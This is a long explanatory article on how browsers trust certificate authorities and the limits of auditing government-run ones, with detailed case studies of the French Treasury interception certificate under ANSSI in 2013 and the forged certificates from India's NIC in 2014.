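# Government-operated certificate authorities and the limits of auditing state signers

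## How browsers come to trust a certificate authority and what its auditors check

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs the digital certificates web browsers use to recognise websites. Each certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, and the CA's signature is evidence that the key belongs to whoever controls that name. Companies and non-profit bodies run most CAs, but governments run, supervise or own some. Between 2013 and 2025, such CAs in France, India, China, Brazil and Croatia signed certificates that the rules forbid while under audit or official supervision. The same problem would arise if a government body held the keys used to sign firmware or operating licences for AI chips.

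### Certificates and chains

When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the private key matching the public key inside. The browser uses that exchange to set up an encrypted connection. With encryption alone, anyone on the network path, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, could offer their own key and impersonate the bank. The certificate prevents this as long as the browser has reason to believe the CA.

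Mozilla ships Firefox with a set of root certificates that the browser can rely on without asking the user. Google, Microsoft and Apple keep similar sets, and the team and rules behind each set are called a root program. In about 2021, Mozilla counted approximately 150 roots in Firefox, with nearly 3,000 intermediate certificates beneath them. Fewer organisations run these certificates. Hall (2013), in *Standards and Industry Regulations Applicable to Certification Authorities*, put the number of publicly trusted CAs at about 65, including government ones.

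Mozilla forbids CAs from signing customers' certificates directly with a root. Instead, a CA uses its root to sign an intermediate certificate, and the holder of the intermediate signs certificates for websites. A browser verifies the intermediate's signature on the website's certificate, then the root's signature on the intermediate, and looks for the root in its own store. If these checks pass and the name on the website's certificate matches the address in the browser's bar, the page opens without a warning.

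The browser does not check whether the CA has any connection to the website. A field in the intermediate marks it as able to sign further certificates, and its signature works for every domain unless it also carries a name constraint, which limits it to listed domains. Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) states that an intermediate carries the full authority of the CA, and that whoever has one can create a certificate for any website they wish to impersonate. An unconstrained intermediate that a CA made for a tax office's internal servers can therefore also be used to sign a certificate for google.com that browsers will accept. Each website's safety depends on the conduct of everyone who holds an intermediate, and the website's owner has never heard of most of them.

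Mozilla encourages CAs to constrain every intermediate but concedes that this may be impractical in some cases. CAs must list new intermediates in a public database within seven days of creating them and have the unconstrained ones audited every year.

### One interception device, step by step

An interception device is a network appliance that decrypts traffic by presenting its own certificate in place of the website's. Many organisations use these devices to look for malware or leaking documents. *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice of guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the practice as a security process but warns that it brings its own risks.

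1. The network administrator installs the device's own root certificate on every office computer.
2. An employee opens a webmail page. The device, which sits between the office and the internet, catches the request before it leaves.
3. The device connects to the real webmail server as if it were the employee's browser.
4. Within moments it forges a certificate for the webmail address, signs it with its own key and sends it to the employee's browser.
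5. The browser follows the chain to the device's root, finds that root in its store and opens the page.
6. The device decrypts whatever passes in either direction, inspects it, encrypts it again and sends it on.

*A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes* (2021) describes much the same sequence and notes that it is common in companies. The later steps depend on the first. A visitor who brings a private laptop into the office gets a browser warning because the laptop doesn't have the device's root certificate installed. According to *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (2018), employees usually notice nothing unless they open the certificate and read who signed it.

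Suppose the device holds an unlimited intermediate from a public CA. The administrator no longer has to make browsers trust the device's certificates, because they already trust the root above that intermediate. The visitor's laptop would give no warning either, and if someone moved the device to a national telephone company, neither would computers across the country. Mozilla therefore may refuse a CA altogether if it knowingly issues certificates like these without the website's knowledge.

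### What the annual audit examines

Root programs require each CA to submit a report from an outside auditor at least once a year, and do not inspect CAs themselves. Most North American CAs use WebTrust, a set of criteria that browser makers have required since 2000, while CAs elsewhere may use equivalent criteria from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. According to Hall, who worked for a CA and wrote for an industry council, a WebTrust audit covers the CA's published business practices, its physical and computer security, and its handling of keys and certificates from creation to expiry.

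In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a private Dutch CA. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) tied the break-in to at least 531 rogue certificates and to an attack on some 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. The breach helped prompt the CA/Browser Forum, a joint body of CAs and browser makers, to adopt tighter security rules, the *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements*, which took effect on 1 January 2013.

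The auditor measures the CA partly against the CA's own practice statement (CPS), a public document describing how it checks applicants, issues certificates and protects its keys. A vague CPS gives the auditor little to test, so Mozilla's current policy, in force since July 2026, bars phrases such as "periodically" or "promptly" where a CA could reasonably give a figure. CAs have until July 2027 to comply. The Baseline Requirements, the common issuance rules for website certificates, take precedence over the CPS.

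The CA also chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit it, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* require the auditor to be independent, to hold the right licence or accreditation and, unless it is an internal government agency, to carry at least a million dollars of liability insurance. Mozilla may also reject an audit and make the CA pay for another from a different firm. A commentator at Unmitigated Risk, a blog on certificate security, compares CA audits to those that preceded the Enron and Wirecard scandals. The comparison is polemical and comes with no figures on how often auditors ignore problems, but the incentive to do so is real.

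Wilson (2026), in *MRSP 3.1*, a discussion thread on changes to Mozilla's policy, describes the result of an audit as an opinion on whether controls are suitably designed and operating effectively, often without much detail on what the controls are or how anyone verified them. The audit covers a past period that may last a year, and the CA then has three months to publish the report, so a forbidden certificate issued on the first day of the period could be fifteen months old before any report covering that day appears.

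The auditor does not have to read every certificate either. The closest thing to a routine inspection of individual certificates is done by the CA itself, which every quarter must check a random sample of at least 3 per cent of those it issues. A 3 per cent sample has a 97 per cent chance of missing a single bad certificate among thousands, and about a 74 per cent chance (0.97^10) of missing all of ten bad ones scattered at random. Such sampling suits recurring faults, such as a misspelt field in every tenth certificate, but is close to useless against one deliberate forgery. It cannot catch certificates that an interception device makes on the spot, because these never enter the CA's records.

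Audits can also have the wrong scope. Mozilla (2025) reported that several audits had left out CA certificates they should have covered, because the CAs misunderstood a rule that depends on what a certificate is capable of signing.

From July 2027, Mozilla will require an additional report from CAs whose roots are trusted for websites. Under Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Guidance*, it should describe the systems, the controls, the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. Mozilla is adding the requirement because ordinary audit reports offer only limited visibility into these details, according to its *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI*. In the thread that Wilson opened, Aaron Gable worried that audit costs would rise substantially, though he thought the industry would benefit from more detailed audits. The CA will share the new report only in confidence, so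 outside researchers will gain little from it directly.

### Detection outside the audit

Pinning is one of two technical measures that can expose a bad certificate without an auditor. Chrome has a built-in list of approved keys for Google's own domains. If the chain of a certificate for google.com contains none of these keys, Chrome refuses the connection and can report the certificate to Google, even if every signature is valid. Chrome makes an exception for roots that an administrator has installed on the computer, so that ordinary office devices keep working. Pinning protects only the domains on the list, so a forged certificate for a small bank would pass.

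Certificate Transparency, which Google developed in 2011, has much broader coverage. Anyone can add certificates to its public logs, but nobody can delete them without being detected. A log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it receives, and Chrome requires such timestamps before it accepts a publicly trusted certificate. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs since 15 June 2026 to log a preliminary version of each website certificate before issuing the final one. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. A CA that wants to help with secret interception must therefore either publish the evidence or supply a certificate that Chrome will reject.

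The logs do not stop a CA from signing a certificate, however, and an entry is useless until somebody reads it. Unmitigated Risk adds that monitoring depends on a small community of volunteers and that some certificates never reach a log. These unlogged certificates matter most for users of software that does not require log timestamps.

### The ladder of sanctions

A root program has power over a CA because it decides what its own software will accept, but it cannot fine the CA or search its premises. It can choose from roughly four steps.

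| Sanction | What the browser does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking one certificate | Blocks that certificate and anything beneath it | The holder, plus its customers if the certificate is an intermediate |
| Name constraint | Accepts the CA only for listed domains, such as those ending in .fr | Customers of the CA with other domains |
| Distrust from a date | Accepts older certificates until they expire and rejects newer ones | The CA's future business |
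| Removal | Drops the root from its store | Every website still using the CA, and its visitors |

A CA can revoke a certificate, and normally must if the certificate broke the rules, but browser makers can also block one directly when they cannot wait for the CA. If they instead distrust only the certificates a CA issues after a set date, existing websites do not suddenly fail. Chrome takes the issue date from the log's timestamp, which the CA cannot backdate. Google also uses this mechanism to retire roots in an orderly way. According to an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker, Bugzilla, the CA Firmaprofesional accepted a cut-off of 30 September 2026 because its root no longer fits Chrome's policy. Certificates issued before a cut-off now expire fairly quickly, because the Baseline Requirements have capped new website certificates at 200 days since March 2026. The cap will fall to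 47 days in 2029.

Removal is the most severe step, and Mozilla reserves the right to remove a CA at any time and for any reason. Each root program decides for itself, so one browser may reject a CA that another still accepts. Removing a CA harms more innocent people when more websites depend on it, which gives root programs a reason to hesitate before removing the most widely used CAs.

### State signers

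Governments can be involved in CAs in several ways. In a state-run CA, a public agency holds the keys and signs certificates. Elsewhere, one public body signs and another in the same administration supervises it, so both may answer to the same minister. A state-owned CA is a separate enterprise that may sell certificates to the public as its competitors do. Some countries also have a national root CA that licenses other organisations as CAs but is not responsible for their compliance. Official labels do not always match these distinctions. Microsoft, for example, defines a "Government CA" as one that has signed its agreement for governments.

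A state may be able to write the audit rules and appoint the auditor for its own CA, while a company can at most pick a lenient auditor. Microsoft accepts such equivalent audits from government CAs, within limits. The state may also have reasons to read encrypted traffic, such as police work or espionage. A commercial CA that helps an eavesdropper mainly risks its business, but an agency funded by the treasury has less to fear from losing customers.

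Private ownership does not guarantee that a CA can be trusted. DigiNotar was a private company, and a government can put pressure on a private CA within its borders. Root programs have mostly applied the same rules to every CA. The commentator at Unmitigated Risk wants scrutiny to take account of a CA's institutional position, but acknowledges that browser makers fear the political consequences and that many people object to penalising a CA for something it has not yet done. Practice has been inconsistent. Root programs shut out DarkMatter, a company with ties to the UAE government that had a clean record as a CA by the same commentator's account, while other state-linked CAs kept their place after documented failures.

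## France, 2013: the Treasury's interception certificate under the national cybersecurity agency

In early December 2013, Google found certificates for several of its own domains that it had never ordered. An interception device had generated them with an intermediate certificate from the French Treasury. The chain ended at IGC/A, a root that browsers trusted for any website. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, operated IGC/A for the state administration. ANSSI belongs to the general secretariat for defence and national security, which answers to the Prime Minister. Public bodies held every signing key in the chain.

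### From the root to the device

Gervase Markham of Mozilla traced the chain in an incident record that Koenig opened under the title *Misissued Google certificates from DCSSI*. DCSSI is ANSSI's former name.

| Certificate | Holder | Role in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Root, IGC/A | ANSSI | Built into browsers |
| Intermediate | Ministry of economics, finance and industry | The only certificate in this chain, apart from the root, that ANSSI signed |
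| Intermediate | Treasury directorate | Named as a root, though here it sat beneath two others |
| Intermediate | Treasury directorate | Named for "signature authentication" |
| Intermediate | Treasury | CA for website certificates |
| Intermediate | Interception device | Signed certificates on the spot |
| Website certificate | Google domains | Generated by the device |

The finance ministry also had its own root certificate, which browsers did not trust. Markham noticed that it used the same key as the certificate ANSSI had signed, and presumed that ANSSI had signed that certificate to make the ministry's private hierarchy publicly trusted. After that, browsers everywhere could accept any certificate the ministry's departments signed, even one meant for internal use.

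Nothing in the certificates restricted the branch. A certificate can cap how many further intermediates may sit beneath it. In Mozilla's *Add IGC/A RSA4096 SHA256 root certificate*, ANSSI's application to include a renewed root, the agency's representative corrected a form that gave the cap as zero, saying it was "of course" unlimited. ANSSI could still have capped the ministry's certificate, but the Treasury was evidently able to add the device's intermediate four levels further down. Browsers also ignore any purpose suggested by a certificate's name. The certificate named for signature authentication had technical permission to sign other certificates, and someone used it to create the Treasury's website CA, which Markham thought looked wrong.

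### Discovery and the first week

Google learned of the certificates late on 3 December, blocked the device's intermediate in Chrome and alerted ANSSI and the other browser makers. *New bad Google MITM cert* (Kaiser, 2013) quotes an email in which Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited the discovery to Chrome's pinning of Google's keys. ANSSI told Mozilla that it had been looking into the matter since Google's first notification, so it apparently learned from Google about the certificates issued under its own root.

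Mozilla's engineers disagreed about which certificate to block. Blocking the device's intermediate would affect the fewest people, but Markham pointed out that the Treasury could replace it immediately and that nobody knew how many other devices existed. Mozilla blocked the Treasury's website CA instead. The French side revoked the same certificate on the morning of 5 December, and Google moved its block up the chain to that certificate. According to ANSSI, technicians deleted the offending certificates and their keys from the equipment that afternoon.

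The revocation would have protected hardly anyone by itself. A certificate normally carries the address of a list or an online service that software can check to see whether the issuer has revoked it. The Treasury's website CA had neither. Higher in the branch, the Treasury directorate had last updated one revocation list in September 2011 and did not plan the next update until September 2014. Browser makers therefore had to deliver the block as a software update, and Mozilla rebuilt what it had thought was the final version of Firefox 26.

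Google published its account on 7 December. Mozilla followed on 9 December with a blog post, *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013), and on 10 December with a security advisory, *Mis-issued ANSSI/DCSSI certificate* (2013), which rated the impact as high.

### Error or decision

ANSSI blamed a human error during work to strengthen IT security at the finance ministry. According to an excerpt of its statement in Softpedia's *French Certificate Authority ANSSI Detects Erroneously Issued Certificates*, the mistake had no consequences for network security for the administration or the public, and ANSSI had revoked the branch "preventively". Google reported that ANSSI also found that the device was a commercial product on a private network whose users knew about the inspection.

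Larry Seltzer, whose email Kaiser also quotes, could imagine someone making an intermediate certificate for a test, but not using it by mistake to sign a certificate for a name under google.com. Jan Schejbal, a frequent contributor to Mozilla's policy forum, wanted to know how anyone "accidentally issues and deploys" an interception certificate. Kaiser suspected that the ministry was spying on its staff, though he called this just a guess.

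The device forged its certificates automatically, so nobody at the Treasury had to decide to sign for Google, which resolves Seltzer's puzzle. Markham came to the same view when he examined the certificates. Schejbal's question is harder to dismiss, because someone had to create an intermediate certificate that could sign for any website and put it into a device meant to intercept traffic, and it is difficult to do either by accident.

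Mozilla gave a different account in 2015, in *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC*. It said that part of the French administration had decided to intercept traffic to block websites it considered unsafe, and had issued itself another intermediate certificate to do so. Mozilla did not name its source for this motive, although Markham had spoken to ANSSI by telephone during the incident. The account fits the certificate chain better than "human error" does, if that phrase means an accident.

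The two versions are compatible if the error came from ignorance of the rules. Phillip Hallam-Baker, another participant in the forum, expected this kind of explanation, because expertise in certificates is rarely spread evenly through an organisation. The ministry's private root makes ignorance more plausible. Treasury staff may have thought they were setting up ordinary office interception under that root, without realising that ANSSI's signature made every browser trust their certificates.

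The evidence establishes that the Treasury's CA signed the device's intermediate and that someone meant the device to intercept traffic. Nobody has produced signs of a break-in, as Markham (2013) noted in *New bad Google MITM cert*. It remains unclear whether the people responsible knew that they were breaking browser rules. ANSSI's statement is the only evidence that the users were informed, and Mozilla could say only that it believed the interception had stayed inside the Treasury's internal network. Google found it odd that someone had observed a certificate outside France. A travelling employee or an office abroad could explain this, but the public part of the incident record offers no explanation.

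Outsiders could not check how long the interception had lasted. Schejbal asked when the Treasury had issued the certificates and first used them, but Google published only the upper part of the chain. Langley (2013), of Google, explained in *New bad Google MITM cert* that text in the remaining certificates revealed details of the French government's security setup, including specific products it might use. This reason was sensible, but it meant that a state signer's need for secrecy limited what the public could learn about its failure.

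### Who audited ANSSI

ANSSI audited its own root, IGC/A, and the CAs beneath it. In 2011, Mozilla had no recent audit statement for IGC/A, got no answer from several contacts at the agency and threatened to recommend removing the root. ANSSI's director general, Pailloux (2011), replied in *Attestation de réalisation d’audits relatifs à l’IGC/A en 2010* that his agency audited every CA that asked to join the root. For 2010, he listed audits of the CAs of the gendarmerie, the foreign ministry and the agriculture ministry. He also listed an audit of the root itself, which had found gaps and led to a plan to correct them. The accounting firm Ernst & Young helped review the agriculture ministry's documents as an experiment in outsourcing.

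The audits followed the French government's general security rules, which incorporate the ETSI standard TS 102 042, so the written criteria resembled those for a commercial CA in Europe. The application file that Mozilla compiled for the renewed root listed the auditor as the general secretariat for national defence, ANSSI's parent body, whereas ANSSI had entered "ANSSI" in its own submission.

Kathleen Wilson, who was responsible for Mozilla's list of CAs, opened the renewed root to public discussion on 2 October 2012 in a thread titled *ANSSI Root Inclusion Request for Renewed Root* (Wilson, 2012). After three weeks without comments, she asked whether she could take the silence as approval. The next day Erwann Abalea, a French participant, asked whether the audit could count as a third-party audit, given that ANSSI and its parent body both reported to the Prime Minister.

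ANSSI replied that national security required the relevant government organisation to audit the French root, and that its auditors and operators worked in two independent teams. Separate teams can catch an operator's careless mistake, but they are less convincing when a finding would embarrass the agency, because the head of both teams signs the letter to Mozilla. Abalea left the matter to others. Wilson recalled that when Mozilla first admitted the root in 2009, it had judged the auditors sufficiently separate from the operators, but she couldn't find the discussion.

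Abalea also pointed out that the audit statement for 2011 cited compliance with the Baseline Requirements, although ANSSI lacked the online revocation-checking service they required. Wilson called this concerning. When she closed the discussion in February 2013, she gave ANSSI three tasks. They concerned unanswered questions from Mozilla, random data in certificates and policy identifiers, but not the auditor's independence.

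It is unclear whether anyone had audited the Treasury's CA. In the application for the renewed root, ANSSI promised that every organisation under the root would follow the government's rules and undergo an audit. But neither the finance ministry nor the Treasury is on Pailloux's list for 2010, and no report on either appears in the published discussions. ANSSI may have audited the ministry in an earlier year, but that audit would not necessarily have covered the Treasury's website CA. Pailloux described checks on CAs that wanted to join the root directly, and the website CA was four levels below it.

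The root's audit records were also out of date by the time of the incident. According to a comment on Steinberg's removal request, *Remove ANSSI / IGC/A Root Certificate*, the latest audit on file dated from the end of 2011. Mozilla should have received a report covering 2012 by March 2013.

An outside auditor might not have found the device. The date of its intermediate certificate isn't public, and ordinary sampling could have missed it. An independent auditor would have had less excuse for attesting to a revocation service that did not exist, since Abalea found that fault from public documents. ANSSI went on approving its own work. In its *Décision d’homologation* (2014), dated 21 January, the director general extended the security approval of the IGC/A platform until November 2018. He relied on the favourable opinion of a commission that had met on 4 November 2013, a month before Google's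 discovery.

### Why Mozilla kept the root

Mozilla had warned every CA in February 2012 that it might remove the root of any subordinate CA it found being used for interception after 27 April. Steinberg argued that Mozilla now had to remove ANSSI's root. More problems emerged in *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate*, a discussion opened by Kathleen Wilson (2013). Rob Stradling, of the commercial CA Comodo, listed certificates under the root. Two from the education ministry were valid for "your.server.address.com", evidently an unedited template, and others had truncated domain names. About 120 entries named private network addresses, which thousands of offices use at once and nobody can own, although ANSSI had told Mozilla that its rules forbade this. Ryan Sleevi added that the agency did not expect to comply fully with the Baseline Requirements until the turn of 2016.

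Schejbal thought this was already more than enough. He said ANSSI should never have given the ministries a CA if they couldn't run it properly. He also thought that a root without a current independent audit should not stay in Firefox long term, even with restrictions. Tim Moses, another participant, said that CAs that tried hard to follow the rules could justifiably be upset.

Kathleen Wilson was more patient. Commenting on another removal request, david's *Distrust PM/SGDN's Root Certificate and Remove It Until the CA is Compliant*, she noted that governments must fit major changes into their budget cycles. Eddy Nigg of StartCom, a competing CA, replied that signing for google.com without checking who owned it had nothing to do with budgets. He was right about the incident, because CAs had been required to verify domain ownership for years, but Wilson's argument fits the missing revocation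 service better.

Disruption was the more serious concern. Brian Smith, a Mozilla engineer, feared that removing the root would break essential public services such as tax collection, and doubted that other browsers would follow. If they did not, French users could have got around Mozilla's decision by switching browsers. But nobody had measured how much depended on the root. Smith had heard that most French government sites used other CAs, and found some with certificates from Entrust and Certplus. Abalea was still working through the hierarchy in his spare time.

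Wilson proposed a name constraint instead, limiting the root to gouv.fr, the government's domain, and possibly a few education domains. She also wanted ANSSI to prove that it met the Baseline Requirements before Mozilla accepted the renewed root. Henri Sivonen objected that if removing the old root was too disruptive, refusing to renew it would eventually be too disruptive as well, so ANSSI could expect Mozilla to give way.

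Even so, the constraint was a harsher penalty than some private CAs had received for similar conduct. In 2012, Mozilla took no specific action against Trustwave, a commercial CA that had knowingly sold a company two intermediate certificates for interception. Mozilla later treated China's CNNIC more harshly than France, partly because CNNIC had given its intermediate certificate to an outside organisation.

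### What the French limit covered

Google announced a wider limit on 12 December. Chrome would accept the root only for .fr and twelve domains of French overseas territories, such as .re for Réunion and .nc for New Caledonia. Mozilla had started on the narrower version, as the engineer Camilo Viecco (cviecco) recorded in *Hard code ANSSI(DCISS) to french gov dns space*, but ANSSI asked it to use Google's list, explaining that the courts, universities and parliament were entitled to certificates from IGC/A and did not use gouv.fr. Mozilla agreed.

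With this limit in place, Firefox would have refused the device's certificate for google.com. Treasury staff would have seen warnings on most foreign websites, and administrators would have had to install a private root on the office computers, as browser rules already required. The limit would not have prevented the Treasury from creating the intermediate or using it on French sites, so Firefox would still have accepted a forged certificate for google.fr. Google never named the domains involved, so we cannot know whether the limit would have stopped every certificate the device made.

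Smith had supported the gouv.fr version because any further mis-issuance would then harm only the French government's own websites. Under the wider list, anyone who obtained an unconstrained intermediate under IGC/A could still impersonate a French bank, newspaper or webmail service whose address ended in .fr. A government has more reason to watch its own residents than to watch other people, and the limit did not protect French residents on .fr sites, the ones they were most likely to use.

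The constraint reached users in the first half of 2014 with version 3.16.1 of NSS, the library Firefox uses to check certificates. In June the Linux distribution Mageia reversed it, explaining in *Updated nss packages fix access to French government root CA signed websites* (2014) that it had broken access to some sites signed by the French government root. Mageia said the root signed for more than gouv.fr, although Mozilla's limit already allowed more than that. Mozilla had also put the constraint in NSS's code and not in its list of roots, which other software makers borrow, so anyone who took the list without the code trusted IGC/A for every domain.

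Sivonen's worry about renewal was never tested. Mozilla intended to apply the same constraint to the new root and kept asking for a proper audit statement and a revocation service. Some time after May 2014, ANSSI dropped the application, citing the complexity and cost of the operation. The old root stayed in Firefox for about three years after the incident. At the CA's request, Mozilla scheduled its removal for after 31 December 2016 and removed it in Firefox 51 in January 2017.

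## India, 2014: a government issuer supervised from within its own ministry

In July 2014, Google again found certificates for its own domains that it had never ordered. They came from the National Informatics Centre (NIC), which runs computer systems for India's government departments and had operated a CA for them since 2003. India had better formal safeguards than France, since a private firm audited NIC's CA and a regulator with statutory powers licensed it. But the regulator belonged to the same ministry as NIC, and it reported fewer forged certificates to Google than Google knew existed.

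### Regulator and issuer under one minister

India's Information Technology Act 2000 created the Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA), an office that licenses CAs and checks that they obey the Act. The CCA also holds the national root key, which it uses to sign an intermediate certificate for each CA it licenses. The licensed CAs then sign certificates for everyone else. Indian courts recognise a digital signature only if its certificate comes from a licensed CA, so officials and companies needed these CAs for much more than websites. When the CCA applied to have Firefox trust its root in 2010, it had seven licensed CAs, according to Mozilla's *Add CCA India root certificate*. Some were private companies, and one served the banks.

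NIC's CA served only public bodies and government-registered companies. It had issued about 250,000 certificates by 2014, according to NewsClick's *Government Digital Security Infrastructure Hacked*. The NIC Certifying Authority's *Digital Signature Certificate Request Form* lists the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology as the CA's parent. The CCA was in the same ministry, as Ben Wilson noted in *In the Wake of Unauthorized Certificate Issuance by the Indian CA NIC*, which he wrote for the CA Security Council, a group of commercial CAs.

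Microsoft had added the CCA's root to the Windows root store, so Internet Explorer, Chrome on Windows and most other Windows programs accepted certificates signed by NIC for any website, although NIC's customers were all Indian. NIC's intermediates evidently had no name constraint limiting them to Indian government domains.

### From the first forgery to revocation

NIC's systems produced the first known forged certificate, for Google, on 25 June and three more, two for Google and one for Yahoo, on 30 June, according to NewsClick. Google learned of the problem on 2 July. It blocked the certificates it had found, using a list of revoked certificates that it sends to every copy of Chrome, and alerted NIC, the CCA and Microsoft. On 3 July, the CCA told Google that it had revoked all three of NIC's intermediate certificates, which the CCA had signed in 2007, 2011 and 2014. Google added them to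 its list.

In India, the CCA used a milder word than "revoked". SiliconIndia's *National Informatics Centre Comes Under Dark Cloud* quotes a notice on the CCA's website, in which the CCA said it had "suspended" the three certificates for security reasons. Indian rules allow a suspended certificate, but not a revoked one, to return to use. The distinction made no difference for most people, because Chrome and Windows blocked the intermediates either way.

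The Windows block took longer to reach everyone. Newer versions of Windows received it automatically, but Microsoft did not release an update for Windows Server 2003 until 17 July. Computers running Windows 7 or Vista stayed exposed if they lacked Microsoft's automatic updater for revoked certificates.

Google did not explain how it found the forgeries. Ben Wilson credited Chrome's pinning of Google's keys, which had also exposed the French device. If he was right, someone had presented at least one forged certificate to a Chrome browser, perhaps only as a test. Microsoft knew of no attacks and Google saw no sign of widespread abuse, but neither could rule out that the forger had intercepted a small number of people's connections.

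### Four certificates or more

On 8 July, the CCA told Google that, according to its investigation, someone had compromised NIC's issuance process and NIC had mis-issued only four certificates, three for Google domains and one for Yahoo domains. Google had already known about one of those three, and it also knew of forged certificates that were not among the four. Google referred to these in the plural, so the total must have been at least six. IBTimes India, relaying a Hindustan Times report, mentioned only one certificate beyond the four.

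Two days later, Microsoft (2014) listed 45 domain names that the forged certificates could be used to impersonate. This figure is much larger than the CCA's but does not by itself contradict it, because a single certificate can cover dozens of names. Microsoft did not say how many certificates there were, but it warned that NIC's subordinate CAs might also have signed certificates for other, as yet unidentified sites.

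Ben Wilson counted 18 Google names and 27 Yahoo names on Microsoft's list. They include webmail pages, the servers from which phones and mail programs collect messages, and Yahoo login and account pages for several countries. Wilson inferred that whoever controlled the issuance meant to undermine the security of the general public. The names support his inference because they seem to have been chosen by someone who wanted passwords and email. An inspection device like the one at the French Treasury instead forges certificates for whatever sites its users visit. Pinning would have stopped the Google forgeries in Chrome, but a mail program on Windows usually had no such protection.

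### Why Google limited the whole root

Google had already blocked NIC's intermediates when it learned of the CCA's count, so every forged certificate beneath them was blocked too, whether or not anyone had found it. The count still mattered because the CCA also vouched for all the other licensed CAs. If the CCA couldn't establish what one of them had signed, with the systems in its own ministry's hands, Google had little reason to rely on its assurances about the rest. Google's shorter explanation, given on 9 July, was that it could "only conclude that the scope of the breach is unknown" and that a root CA is responsible for all certificates issued under its authority.

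The CCA may have reported four certificates in good faith. Matt Thomlinson, Microsoft's vice-president for security services, warned in a letter of 25 July, quoted by IBTimes India, that an attacker on the network could tamper with audit logs and erase evidence of issuance. If that happened, investigators who relied on the surviving logs would have counted too few certificates. In 2014 Chrome did not yet require CAs to publish ordinary certificates in Certificate Transparency logs, so outsiders had no independent record to compare with NIC's. Google knew the count was wrong only because it had happened to see some of the missing certificates.

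Google announced that a future version of Chrome would accept the Indian root only for seven domains and the names beneath them:

| Domain | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| gov.in and nic.in | Government bodies, including NIC |
| ac.in | Universities and other academic institutions |
| rbi.org.in | The Reserve Bank of India |
| bankofindia.co.in | Bank of India |
| ncode.in and tcs.co.in | Two companies with licensed CAs |

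This limit was much tighter than the French one, which allowed certificates for any name ending in .fr. Chrome would reject a forged certificate for an Indian newspaper or webmail service, even one under .in, if it came from a CA beneath the national root. But the limit did not protect people using government sites, and it applied only to Chrome. Microsoft distrusted the three NIC intermediates, but its advisory announced no limit on the root, so Internet Explorer still trusted the other licensed CAs for every domain.

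### What the government said about the cause

Ravi Shankar Prasad, the minister responsible for both NIC and the CCA, answered questions in Parliament on 4 August. According to *Digital Certificates* (2014), a record from the Lok Sabha, the lower house, he said the findings suggested an electronic intrusion into the CA's systems "from outside India". NIC had to overhaul its technical, physical and procedural arrangements, and every other Indian CA had to review its security. Prasad did not say how many certificates the intruders had obtained. Their reported location does little to identify them, since attackers commonly connect through computers in other countries.

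Microsoft's advisory points to a possibility that the minister did not mention, which is that someone outside NIC had obtained an intermediate certificate. One passage blames the incident on a subordinate CA certificate that NIC had improperly issued, while others refer to the misuse of a subordinate CA. Ben Wilson could not tell whether an outsider had obtained such a certificate. If one had, a count of the false certificates based on NIC's records would be less trustworthy. Intruders who slip false requests into NIC's system leave entries in its records, at least until they delete them. But with an intermediate certificate and its key, they can sign certificates on their own computers without leaving any trace in those records.

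NewsClick published a more damaging account from an unnamed source in the ministry's IT department. The source said that a fire had disabled NIC's main site in New Delhi about a month earlier, and that a backup site in Hyderabad had taken over the signing without the full audit the CCA should have done first. The source also claimed that officials were refusing the national computer emergency team access to the logs, and thought the culprit could have been an insider. Nobody has confirmed any of this, and the article is an opinion piece. If the backup site did start signing without a full audit, the regulator missed a check just when the CA was moving to different equipment.

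The government never published the investigators' report or shared it with Microsoft, whereas the published report on the DigiNotar break-in, *Black Tulip*, let outsiders examine how investigators had counted the rogue certificates. Thomlinson complained of the CCA's "reluctance" to share the Indian report and questioned the trustworthiness of India's whole certification system. The Register's *FAKE Google web SSL certificates tip-toe out from Indian authorities* (2014) quotes Mikko Hypponen, of the security company F-Secure, who was unsure whether it would be worse if NIC had been hacked or if it hadn't. Ajay Kumar, whom IBTimes India identified as NIC's director general, said that auditors had investigated from 4 to 7 July and that NIC had taken urgent steps to fix the weaknesses. Four days is a short time to investigate an intruder who may have altered the logs.

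### The audits NIC had to undergo

India's rules for CAs, issued in 2000 under the Information Technology Act, required each CA to have a full audit every year. This audit covered nine subjects, including physical security, technology, contracts and compliance with the CA's own practice statement. The CA also had to audit its security policy, physical security and planning every six months, and the repository where it published certificates every quarter. It had four weeks after each audit to send the report to the CCA.

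The rules also barred an auditor from supplying the CA with hardware, software or services, and from having any other financial or legal relationship with it. Each CA appointed its own auditor, but the CCA had to recognise the firm first. NIC repeated these conditions in its practice statement, according to Mozilla's *Add NIC Certifying Authority Root Certificate*, a set of working notes on NIC's application to join Firefox's root store.

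CyberQ Consulting, a private firm on the CCA's list, audited NIC in February 2010 but did not publish its report. Instead, NIC gave Mozilla an "Audit Equivalency Certificate", in which CyberQ stated that NIC met the CCA's guidelines and that these were equivalent to WebTrust 1.0. Kathleen Wilson emailed the firm to check the document, and one of its directors confirmed in January 2011 that it was authentic. This ruled out a forgery by NIC but did not show that the two sets of criteria matched. Ben Wilson later found it hard to accept the equivalence without more detail.

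NIC may have passed further annual audits before the intrusion, but none appears in Mozilla's file. The working notes, from 2013 or later, still cite the February 2010 statement and include a request for a current one. Even if CyberQ was right about WebTrust 1.0, its statement was almost three years older than the network security rules that the CA/Browser Forum introduced after DigiNotar.

### Where oversight was weak

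The criteria lacked detail for a CA that could sign for any website. The CCA's guideline on website certificates, published in April 2013, was only two pages long. Kathleen Wilson asked when the licensed CAs would have to comply with it, how anyone would verify that they did, and what the CCA planned to do about the Baseline Requirements. The public record of the CCA's application contains no reply. NIC's practice statement said that NIC would query the appropriate domain registry before issuing a website certificate, but did not explain how the result would show that the applicant controlled the domain.

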